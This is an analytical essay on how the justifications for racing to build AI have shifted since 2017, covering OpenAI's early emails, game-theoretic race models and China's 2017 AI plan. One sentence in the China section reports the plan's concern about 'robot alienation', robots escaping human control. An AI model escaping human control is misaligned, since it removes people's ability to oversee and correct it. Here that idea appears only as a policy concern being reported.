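# Changing justifications for speeding up AI development since 2017

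## What a race argument claims and how to test it against evidence

A race argument is the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) should be built fast because someone worse will otherwise build it first. AI companies and American officials have made such arguments since 2017. The competitor they named was often China, sometimes another company, and at times only unspecified "bad actors". They have used these arguments to ask for public money, limits on what China may buy, and lighter regulation at home.

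In January 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, took a strong new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that Trump had been right to scrap his predecessor's AI rules (Fox Business, *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order*). In May 2026, Trump called off the signing of a new AI order, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that he didn't want anything to "get in the way of that lead" (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump explains why he postponed signing AI executive order*).

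So both a close rival and a rival left behind were given as reasons against rules. But twelve days later Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*), so the two statements don't prove bad faith. They do raise the question, which applies to nearly ten years of similar statements, of whether the conclusions of race arguments change when the facts about the rival change.

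### Basic terms

Many race arguments concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Superintelligence would be far more capable than any human. Definitions of AGI vary. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) requires a system to equal the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for systems that can automate most human tasks. The definition affects when a race to AGI would end. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that a few people think AGI has already arrived, whereas 2,778 experts surveyed in 2023 gave even odds that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047.

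A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that builds the most capable AI models. Some developers keep their models on their own servers, while others publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, adapt and run. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) points out that American regulators cannot directly control a Chinese lab's release of such a model.

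Export controls here are American rules that limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They began with restrictions on particular firms. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) dates the decisive shift to October 2022, when the Commerce Department targeted the computing power that frontier AI needs. The government added further restrictions in 2023 and 2024.

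### The premises

A complete race argument needs five premises:

1. Someone will build powerful AI whether or not we do.
2. A rival is close.
3. The rival would do worse with it than we would.
4. Our speed changes who arrives first.
5. The gain from arriving first outweighs the danger that the extra speed adds.

Speakers seldom state all five, and the ones they leave out are often the most doubtful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the version of the race argument that applies to states from four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon; whoever controls it gains a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate everyone else; a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage; and some other actor is racing or likely to race. These assumptions explain why it would matter who gets AGI first, but they don't establish that hurrying changes who does, or what harm it would do. *Mutually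 Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law article on the case for dropping AI rules to win the race, concentrates on those two questions.

The claim that someone will build the technology anyway rules out the possibility that nobody builds it, and so removes much of the builder's responsibility. But the claim is a prediction about other people's choices, which depend partly on what the builder does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes this reasoning as an obstacle to slowing down, since each firm may think that if it slows, a rival will press ahead. The paper adds that rivals who share an interest in avoiding a disaster can also restrain one another. Two parties may each race because each is sure the other will, making both predictions come true when they did not have to.

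A rival's closeness depends on both ability and intent, which speakers often conflate. A rival may have excellent models but use them to automate factories rather than to pursue superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". A Chinese model's high benchmark score does little to refute that judgment, because it is evidence only of ability.

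News about technology affects the premise about the rival's character less than it affects the other four. When the rival is China, the usual reason given for this premise is that an authoritarian state would use AI to entrench its control at home and extend it abroad. A new model release does not change how likely that is. When the rival is another American company, the speaker has to state a different reason.

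Moving faster may not change who arrives first, because the rival may be too far behind to matter, may copy whatever the leader does, or may speed up in response. Abiri stresses copying, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, so dropping rules to move faster may achieve very little. Abiri also argues that well-designed rules often do not slow companies down. This second argument is weaker because much of the research behind it concerns environmental regulation, and a car maker adapting to emission limits is only loosely comparable to a lab waiting for a safety test.

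The potential gains and dangers of a race are not independent. One catastrophe Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list is preventive war. A state that believes the winner will dominate everyone has a motive to attack before anyone wins. That motive grows with the size of the prize, so a speaker who describes a larger prize must also account for a greater danger of war.

### Four parts that can change

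Four parts of a race argument can change while its structure stays the same. The rival is whoever the speaker wants to beat. The lead is how far ahead the speaker's side is, usually in months. The finish line is what counts as winning, and the prescription is what the speaker uses the argument to call for.

Since 2022, American policy has treated China as the rival in the AI race, but the meaning of winning has changed and the prescription for chips has nearly reversed. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article openly critical of the race story, officials under President Biden feared that China would reach AGI first and gain lasting dominance, so they restricted its supply of chips. Several of Trump's officials doubted that AGI was near. Winning came to mean that the world would run on American technology, and Sacks argued that it was better for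 Chinese AI systems to run on American chips than for China to develop its own.

The choice of finish line determines whether a race argument can ever expire. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that a race has a clearly defined goal state, and that for this reason there is no such thing as a GDP race. AGI is vaguely defined, but it can still serve as a finish line. The White House page *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* gives the advantage to whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem". No lead is final under that definition, because a country can have the largest ecosystem one year and lose that position the next.

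### A test with numbers

A race argument is evidence-tracking if its conclusion changes when the facts it rests on change. A reader cannot judge this from one statement, because the answer depends on what the speaker would have said if the facts had been different.

Probability theory gives a way to make that precise. Take the chance that a speaker would call for speed if the lead were narrow, and divide it by the chance that the same speaker would call for speed if the lead were wide. The result is the likelihood ratio, and it fixes how much a listener should learn from the call:

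odds of a narrow lead after the call = odds before the call × likelihood ratio

Suppose a listener puts the chance of a narrow lead and a wide lead at 50% each, which is odds of one to one. If the speaker would call for speed with probability 0.9 in either case, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1, so hearing the call leaves the listener's belief at 50%.

Now suppose the speaker calls for speed with probability 0.9 when the lead is narrow and 0.3 when it is wide. The ratio is 3, so a call moves a listener from even odds to three to one, or a 75% belief that the lead is narrow. The speaker would call for speed on 90 of 100 occasions with a narrow lead and 30 of 100 with a wide one, so 90 of the 120 calls come from narrow leads. The speaker would stay silent on 10 of the narrow occasions and 70 of the wide ones, so a listener who hears no call should lower their belief that the lead is narrow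 to 12.5%.

| Chance of a call if the lead is narrow | Chance of a call if the lead is wide | Likelihood ratio | Belief in a narrow lead after a call | Belief after no call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 75% | 12.5% |

These probabilities are only illustrations. In practice, one has to compare what speakers said when the lead looked narrow with what they said when it looked wide, and judge roughly whether the ratio is far from one.

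A call with a likelihood ratio of 1 is uninformative no matter how many people repeat it. Calls from ten speakers, each with a ratio of 3, would be overwhelming evidence if each speaker had judged the matter independently, but if nine of them are repeating the tenth, the listener has heard only one opinion.

An estimate of the lead should also be assessed separately from a call for speed, since their merits can differ. In January 2025 Sacks put the American lead at three to six months, according to Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*. He reasoned that DeepSeek's model was about as capable as one OpenAI had released some four months earlier, which others could check. Listeners could learn from his estimate even if he would have opposed the rules regardless of the size of the lead. Trump's description in May 2026, "a very substantial lead", gives listeners much less to check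 (Mitchell, 2026, *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*).

### What a wide lead is good for

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the clearest reason to expect the size of the lead to matter to a race argument's conclusion. In its small mathematical model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

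Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e), the chance that the leader's AI works times the value to the runner-up of a rival's success. The two are equal when s = Δ/e. If the leader chose any more safety than that, the runner-up would gain by overtaking. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety once Δ reaches e.

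With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.2 leaves an 80% chance of disaster, a lead of 0.6 leaves 40%, and a lead of 1 leaves none. Halving the enmity doubles the caution that a small lead allows, so at e = 0.5 a lead of 0.2 leaves a 60% chance of disaster. A sincere racer in this model uses the whole lead for safety, and hurries, with regret, because the rival is close. An argument that treats a wide lead as a reason to take fewer precautions contradicts the model.

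It is less clear whether real people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), paired participants repeatedly chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps that added to their own risk of a setback. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often they chose the unsafe move. Seeing their opponent choose it made them markedly more likely to do the same. When both players had just played safe, those who were ahead tended to be more careful, but this result came from an exploratory analysis and was statistically significant in only one of its two fullest versions. For players who had just made an unsafe move, the estimates point slightly the other way. This evidence is thin and comes from a game with small stakes, but it fits the suspicion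 that being ahead mainly increases caution among people who were already cautious.

### When a constant conclusion is right

A speaker who fails the likelihood test may still be correct. If going fast is the best choice whatever the size of the lead, a speaker is right to recommend it every time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe payoffs with this property. If neither side races, each gets 3; if both race, each gets 2; if only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. No information about the rival would change the decision to race, because racing yields 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races.

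They print this table, a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in order to reject it. In their view, it leaves out most of the catastrophic risk that racing adds and is built as if one cannot influence the rival's choice. They grant that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race. The disagreement is thus about the payoffs, specifically how dangerous the technology is.

Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar conclusion with a model in which the race goes on indefinitely. Two firms continually choose how fast to advance, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, slower than a firm at full speed. Once the more advanced firm passes the safety threshold, the limit of what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Under the strategy Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, a firm that is behind always races, while the leader advances a chosen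 distance past the threshold and then pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. The leader again uses its lead to wait, but only if the danger is large enough. If the risk is low and a further condition on how heavily the firms discount the future holds, two firms that start level at the safety threshold will race forever, and no other outcome is stable.

In the model, two firms at the safety threshold do at least as well by both keeping pace with safety progress as by both racing when the yearly risk of disaster from racing is at least (1 − g)(α − β). Here g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full development speed, and α − β is the rate at which both firms' profits grow when they advance together at full speed. If profits would grow by 10% a year and safety moves at half speed, the minimum risk is 5% a year. When the risk is somewhat higher than this, both firms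 may still race because each expects the other to.

This is the best defence available to someone who calls for speed whatever the lead over the rival. But anyone who uses it should stop citing the lead, since their conclusion doesn't depend on it, and should be ready to slow down if new evidence shows that the danger is greater than it seemed.

A speaker can also reach the same conclusion in every case because they don't know the size of the lead. In a second version of the model by Armstrong and colleagues, no team knows any team's capability, including its own, so every team picks the same level of safety. Someone who can't tell how far behind the rival is has little choice but to give the same answer every time. A speaker who has just stated the size of the lead can't give that reason.

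### Three checks on the record

The opposite error is to conclude that an argument has changed when only the speakers have. The officials who restricted chip sales to China under Biden and those who favoured selling under Trump were different people, with different beliefs about AGI and, as Transformer documents, ties to different companies, so the position could have shifted without anyone changing their mind. The statements of January 2025 and May 2026 also came from different people, Sacks and Trump, whose individual views may have stayed constant.

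Three checks help test a race argument against evidence: comparing what the same speaker said at different times, looking for a stated condition that would end the argument, and seeing whether the recommended action changed.

Comparing a speaker's earlier and later statements is a useful test only if the facts changed in between. In July 2026, Axios reported, Sacks used the strong performance of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, to argue against American regulation, much as he had used DeepSeek's model eighteen months before. Both times a Chinese lab had done well, so a speaker who was following the evidence would also have repeated the argument. The statements Sacks made when China seemed to be falling behind are better evidence of whether his argument changes with the facts.

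Race arguments often lack a condition for stopping. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued in 2024 for an all-out American effort, included one in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote. He proposed that once it was clear the United States would decisively win, it should offer China noninterference and a share of the benefits in return for limits on the spread of the technology. Including a condition counts in his favour, but whether victory is "clear" is largely a matter of judgment, and a government that is ahead may be slow to conclude that its lead is decisive.

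Changes in the policy a race argument recommends are harder to interpret, because a new request can be a response to new facts or a new use for an old slogan. The reversal on chip sales to China is at least consistent with a change in the goal of the race. Each advanced chip sold to China helps a rival if the goal is to reach AGI first, but counts towards winning if the goal is a share of the world market. We would still need to explain why the goal changed, and whether anything that happened in China prompted the change.

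## OpenAI's early reasons for speed, from Google to China, 2015–2018

OpenAI's founders first raced against another American company, Google. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. Since AI was coming anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message. Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, with a nonprofit holding the technology on the world's behalf. He added that the project would of course support all regulation. That December he and Musk announced OpenAI with the engineer Greg Brockman, the former Google researcher Ilya Sutskever and several others.

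The email is public because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of betraying its nonprofit mission. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict therefore did not settle which founder had betrayed the others. The emails show what the founders told one another in private, but OpenAI and Musk each had reasons to publicise only some of them, and some passages remain blacked out.

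### Fear of Google

In his email, Altman relied on two of the five premises of a race argument: that somebody will build the technology regardless, and that the rival would do worse with it. He defended neither and did not estimate how close Google was.

Musk gave a reason for distrusting Google when he testified in April 2026 that OpenAI originated in an insult from Google's co-founder Larry Page. He said Page had called him "specieist", meaning someone who unfairly favours his own species (Fortune, 2026). In February 2016, Musk was worried about DeepMind, the London lab that Google had bought two years earlier, and its chief, Demis Hassabis. He told Brockman that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* quotes this along with other court exhibits in which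 Hassabis is the main rival. Musk cited nothing Hassabis had said or done as evidence of this philosophy.

In an email that OpenAI (2024) published during the lawsuit, Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years, though perhaps not 50%. Sutskever replied that nobody could build AI yet because the key ideas were missing. But Musk had already said that, given such uncertainty, it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors".

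That rule errs on the side of fear, which makes sense if losing to a would-be dictator is much worse than hurrying for nothing. But someone who follows it will tend to report a close rival whether or not the rival is close, so the report becomes weaker evidence that one is. The rule also assumes that hurrying does little harm, and the fifth premise is about whether that is true.

Google's lead was real. Sutskever estimated in July 2017 that Google Brain, another of the company's research groups, had around 100,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models. OpenAI had 600 and wanted 5,000. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, agreed in pre-trial testimony that Google had been by far the dominant company in machine learning around 2015.

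OpenAI was a newcomer trying to catch up, whereas the American officials of later years were defending a lead. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a newcomer who narrows the lead makes disaster more likely, because the leader then has less room for caution. The founders could have answered that the model covers only accidents, and that they feared what Google would do with an AI that worked. That answer is fair, but it means the case for OpenAI depends on its being a safer owner than Google.

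### The founders' distrust of one another

By September 2017 two of the founders doubted that it would be. The founders had all concluded that AGI would take billions of dollars of computing, more than a nonprofit could easily raise, and were negotiating over a for-profit company. According to OpenAI, Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the job of chief executive.

On September 20, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email on behalf of himself and Brockman. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create one, and so thought it "a bad idea to create a structure where you could become a dictator". They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. Musk replied nine minutes later that he'd had enough and that discussions were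 over.

Musk had described his terms differently. A week earlier he had written that he would control the company at first but that this would "change quickly", with a board that might grow to sixteen members and leave him about a quarter of the influence. Altman, in court fighting Musk's lawsuit, testified that when the co-founders asked what would happen to Musk's control if he died, Musk said that perhaps it should pass to his children. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, also report Altman saying that OpenAI began partly from the belief that no one person should control AGI, however good their intentions.

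If that was the belief, beating Google could never have been enough. The third premise of a race argument compares the rival with "us", and in 2017 the founders could not agree on which of them "us" meant. None of them suggested in this exchange that OpenAI should therefore build more slowly. They kept the nonprofit for the time being, and Musk left the board in February 2018.

### China in the emails and before officials

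China appears in the emails in July 2017. According to *China's Advanced AI Research*, China's State Council published a plan that year to make the country the world's leading AI power by 2030. Musk forwarded a newspaper article on the subject to Brockman and Sutskever, commenting, "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop", and adding that this was maybe "another reason to change course". Brockman agreed completely and proposed three stages: a nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company doing research and making hardware from 2018, and eventually a "government project", with question marks for the date.

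Musk's comment is about theft. He did not write that China was ahead or that it was trying to build AGI. Building faster does little to prevent theft, and it creates more to steal. Better security would be the natural response, and Brockman may have had that in mind when he listed a government project, but the text after his list is redacted. Eight days earlier, after a meeting with Musk, Brockman had reported that he, Musk and Sutskever all doubted that a nonprofit was still the right structure. The news from China was therefore "another reason" for a change they were already planning.

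That summer, Altman reportedly warned US intelligence officials that China had already begun an "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions in public money to keep up, according to a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. When the officials pressed him for evidence, he said, "I've heard things." He made the claim at several meetings. After one of them, he told an official that he would follow up with evidence, but he never did. The blogger thezvi quotes the passage in *OpenAI #16*, and Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (April 6, 2026) also covers the investigation.

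Landymore reports in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched "Insane" Plan* that one official looked into the claim and concluded that it "was just being used as a sales pitch". Kanchwala (2026) writes in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme.

Altman told the magazine that he "does not recall describing Beijing's efforts in exactly this way", which leaves open the possibility that he described them in a similar way. He later called the profile "incendiary" in a blog post written after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house (TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to 'Incendiary' New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* reprints part of the post).

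The account depends partly on officials' memories of meetings held almost nine years earlier, and a failure to find a secret programme doesn't prove that there was none. China's published ambitions also gave an American executive honest grounds for concern. But a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 is very different from a crash programme to build AGI, and Altman apparently could not cite any other evidence. According to OpenAI's own timeline, it found in early 2017, before the Chinese plan came out, that it would need billions of dollars for computing, so Altman could have arrived at the figure he requested without knowing anything about China.

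Marantz told a radio interviewer that the enemy in Altman's Manhattan Project analogy was China "in a national security context" and Google in a corporate one (WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*). Raising China with an intelligence agency is not dishonest, since Google's market position is not the agency's concern. But in their private letters of 2017, the founders dwell on Google's chips and on Hassabis. Musk and Brockman did discuss China that July, but in the legible part of their exchange they wrote only about theft and OpenAI's structure, which is odd if the founders believed that a Chinese crash programme threatened to overtake them.

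### The countries plan

The New Yorker also reported that in 2017 Page Hedley, OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, gave executives a presentation on how to avoid an AI arms race, perhaps through a coalition of labs that would work with an international body. Brockman reportedly proposed instead that OpenAI make money by playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, possibly in a bidding war. This idea was known inside OpenAI as the "countries plan".

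Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, called it "a prisoner's dilemma, where all of the nations need to give us funding", and said it "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous". The magazine reported that executives raised the approach with at least one potential donor and abandoned it later that month after several employees talked about quitting.

OpenAI called this account "ridiculous". It told the magazine that, at most, people had "batted around" ideas "at a high level" for encouraging nations to cooperate, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*. Brockman has said that he was not serious. Marantz recalled another defence, that the company had talked about giving the technology to governments, not selling it.

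On the other side, Farrow and Marantz reviewed documents from the time. Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher, had told a similar story in 2024, but he had heard it second-hand from several people, according to Al-Sibai's *Former OpenAI Employee Says Company Had Plan to Start AGI Bidding War*. Clark now works for Anthropic, a competitor. OpenAI concedes that the executives discussed some scheme involving several nations, so the remaining dispute is mostly about how seriously they took the idea.

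Clark's comparison is exact because, as in the payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss, each country would pay for fear of being the only one to hold back. Someone arguing for speed ordinarily has to show that the rival is racing, but a company that sells to both sides can cause the race itself. It would also have to give up the premise that the rival must not have the technology, because the rival would be a customer. If both of the New Yorker's stories are right, OpenAI's leaders were warning Washington about China in the same year that they considered taking China's money.

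### The Charter and its end condition

OpenAI published a more careful version of its reasoning in its 2018 Charter, which defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI argued that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence AGI's effect on society, and that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. The Charter does not name a rival.

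The Charter also contains a stop-and-assist clause, in which OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development might turn into a race that left no time for safety precautions. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

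Brockman had raised the idea with Musk in January 2018. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote, adding that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race".

The promise follows from the race argument. If the reason to hurry is that someone worse will otherwise build AGI first, that reason disappears when the leading project is no worse. In the Armstrong model, this is the case of zero enmity, in which a team has no motive to overtake its rival. OpenAI explicitly accepted this consequence, saying it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe AGI that benefited everyone.

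Race arguments rarely come with a written end condition, but OpenAI promised to give up the race if it was losing, which is when a company's investors and staff would least want it to. This condition is more demanding than Aschenbrenner's later proposal, under which the United States would offer China terms once it was clearly winning.

The wording is weak because OpenAI did not define "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious" or appoint anyone else to judge, so the company would decide for itself whether to stop competing with a rival. In 2018 the obvious candidate was DeepMind, but the people at OpenAI who would have had to approve it had written a few months earlier that DeepMind's chief might become a dictator.

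The suggested trigger makes "comes close" more specific, but someone still has to estimate the probability. Suppose a rival puts its own chance of success within two years at 60%, and OpenAI puts it at 40%. The Charter offers no way to settle the disagreement. Or suppose both agree on 60% for the rival and 55% for OpenAI, the kind of close race the clause was meant for. Each is then more likely than not to succeed, and it is unclear whether the rival has come close "before we do".

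The promise also applies only to responsible rivals, so the hurried final stretch that OpenAI feared could still happen against a careless one. It also required little of OpenAI in 2018, because the two-year trigger was still far off. That January, Brockman told Musk that he and Sutskever could persuade reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years.

Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, put the clause at the top of a list of safety demands when OpenAI was negotiating with Microsoft in 2019. According to the New Yorker passages that thezvi quotes, Altman agreed, but Amodei then found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. By the magazine's account, Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him and eventually made another colleague confirm it. Altman doesn't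 remember this. Amodei now runs a competitor, Anthropic, and eighty per cent may be too high, because a company can help a rival without merging with it. But if he is right about the contract, then about a year after OpenAI made the promise, Microsoft gained a veto over one of the main ways to keep it, long before OpenAI issued new principles in 2026.

### How the arguments changed

The Charter meets one of the three checks on a race argument, at least on paper, because it states an end condition. The other two are whether the same speaker's statements changed with the facts and whether the recommended action changed with them.

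If the New Yorker is right, the rival Altman named changed from Google in 2015 to China in 2017. Google was still as formidable, but his audience and the amount of money OpenAI needed had changed. Beijing's plan was new and could explain why he talked about China at all, but it can't explain a claim about a secret AGI programme.

Musk did revise his estimates in response to evidence. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who ran AI at Tesla, sent him a count showing that Google had submitted 83 papers to a leading conference, while the top universities had submitted 20 to 30 each. Musk told the other founders the same day that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". By December, after an article on DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero, he said that unless OpenAI's execution and resources changed dramatically, its chance of being relevant was "0%", adding "Not 1%".

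Musk's advice changed much less. In 2016 it was to pay whatever the best researchers cost, in early 2018 to expand OpenAI or attach it to Tesla, and by the end of that year, according to OpenAI, to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it". That last advice allowed for giving up, and he had already left the board. In 2023 he founded a competitor, xAI. In February 2018, Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, had urged him instead to find a way to slow Hassabis down, which she thought was the one clearly good thing he could do. Musk doubted that he could "in a meaningful way".

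OpenAI's founders started in 2015 with a nonprofit that would give away its research. In January 2016, Sutskever wrote that it should become less open as AI got closer, because someone "unscrupulous" with enough hardware could use its published work to build an unsafe system. By 2017, the founders wanted billions of dollars and a company with its own chips.

Most of this followed from what the founders had learned about the technology. In June 2017 Sutskever reported that researchers could now combine hundreds of processors in a single experiment, which made the smallest competitive cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before. That was a good reason to seek more money, and it had little to do with competitors. If the founders had discovered that summer that Google was years further from AGI than they thought, they would still have needed just as many chips to build it themselves.

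In January 2018, Karpathy warned Musk that if OpenAI could not seriously compete with Google, continuing to publish its research might make things worse, because Google could copy any advance and run it at a far larger scale. By that reasoning, a lab too far behind should stop publishing, or stop work altogether. Karpathy preferred to attach OpenAI to Tesla, whose car sales could pay for the computing.

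## The national AI plans of 2017 and what China has done since

The Chinese government published its official AI plan in the summer of 2017, the same summer that Altman reportedly told intelligence officials about a secret Chinese AGI programme. Canada and Japan had published their plans a few months earlier, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Finland followed before the end of the year. Dutton (2018), in *Building an AI World*, counted 18 countries that had announced some form of AI strategy after Canada. The race for global leadership in AI "has officially begun", Dutton wrote in *An Overview of National AI Strategies*, though no two of the strategies were alike.

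### Canada, Japan, the UAE and Finland

Canada's universities were among the leaders in deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, and employers around the world wanted to hire the people they trained. According to the OECD's *Pan-Canadian AI Strategy*, the government set up a C$125 million programme to keep these researchers and attract more. In the Department of Finance Canada's *Growing Canada's Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the finance minister, Bill Morneau, linked the spending to "good, well-paying middle-class jobs".

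Japan's plan, also from March 2017, covered productivity, health and elderly care, transport, and information security. Officials expected AI to spread in three phases, first within separate services, then through public use and new industries, and finally across fields as they merged (summarised in DataGovHub's *Japan AI Strategy*). Two years later, the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council's *AI Strategy 2019* (2019) admitted that Japan had fallen behind while American and Chinese companies fought for supremacy. The council therefore aimed to lead in medicine, farming, logistics and manufacturing, where some thought the decisive contest was still to come. Japan wanted AI mainly because its population was ageing and shrinking, a reason that did not depend on who was ahead.

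The UAE launched its AI strategy in October 2017 to improve government performance and speed up development projects. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *His Highness Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid launches UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2017) described the strategy as the first of its kind in the world, although Canada, Japan and China had announced national AI plans earlier.

In December a working group set out how Finland could become a leader in applying AI, rather than inventing it. "The race for the utilisation of artificial intelligence has started," the group wrote in *Finland's Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), published by the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment. The group was encouraged by a comparison of 11 developed countries in which only the United States stood to gain more growth from AI than Finland. Its eight proposals included opening up data and setting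 up a master's degree in AI.

So a government can talk about a race without arguing that falling behind a rival is dangerous. The Finnish government wanted to use AI early because it would make Finland richer, and that reasoning holds even if no competitor is a threat. A Finnish hospital that adopts a diagnostic tool a year after a Swedish one loses only a year of the tool's benefits.

### China's New Generation AI Development Plan

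The State Council, China's cabinet, released its plan on July 20, 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by a group of China specialists, makes the text available in English. Officials set targets for three dates:

| Year | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries | Law and safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas |
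| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory; some technologies world-leading | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First AI laws; ability to assess and control safety |
| 2030 | World-leading; the world's primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More comprehensive laws and norms |

To meet these targets, the core industry would have to grow by about 22% a year from 2020 to 2025 and by 20% a year from 2025 to 2030, when it would be worth around $150 billion. The targets do not include AGI. The closest items are "brain-inspired intelligence" and "autonomous intelligence", two of several fields in which officials hoped for major breakthroughs by 2030.

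The State Council gave international competition as its first reason. It wrote that the major developed countries were treating AI as a way to strengthen their economies and security, and that China had to "firmly seize the strategic initiative". It also hoped AI would revive a slowing economy and help with an ageing population and a damaged environment.

Chinese officials also justified AI development as a means of control. They wrote that AI could "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner", which would help to maintain social stability. Americans who argue that China would do worse things with AI can point to that sentence and to what China has done since. *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a Chinese police general boasting of using AI against "terrorists" in Xinjiang, the home of the persecuted Uighur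 minority. The State Council also wanted AI in military command and defence equipment, and planned for civilian and military researchers to share their results.

Much of this resembles an American race argument: others are building the technology and are ahead, so China must hurry. But the State Council left out the premise about the rival's character. It did not argue that the world would be in danger if Americans got there first. It wanted a "first-mover advantage" for China, much as a company might.

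Chinese officials claimed a world lead in speech and image recognition, and second place in research papers and patents. But they acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few top researchers.

On safety, the State Council promised to work out who is legally responsible when an AI system does harm, to make systems traceable, and to supervise both their design and their use. It planned to test AI products for safety and to prepare for emergencies. It also called for international work on "robot alienation", which apparently means robots escaping human control. In the short term, officials would concentrate on lost jobs. The State Council gave little detail about the rules it promised to write, but officials wanted safety laws for self-driving cars and service robots soon, to "lay a legal foundation for the rapid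 application of new technology". They saw regulation partly as a way to speed up AI development, whereas American opponents of regulation have often cited competition with China as a reason not to regulate.

### AlphaGo and the American reports of 2016

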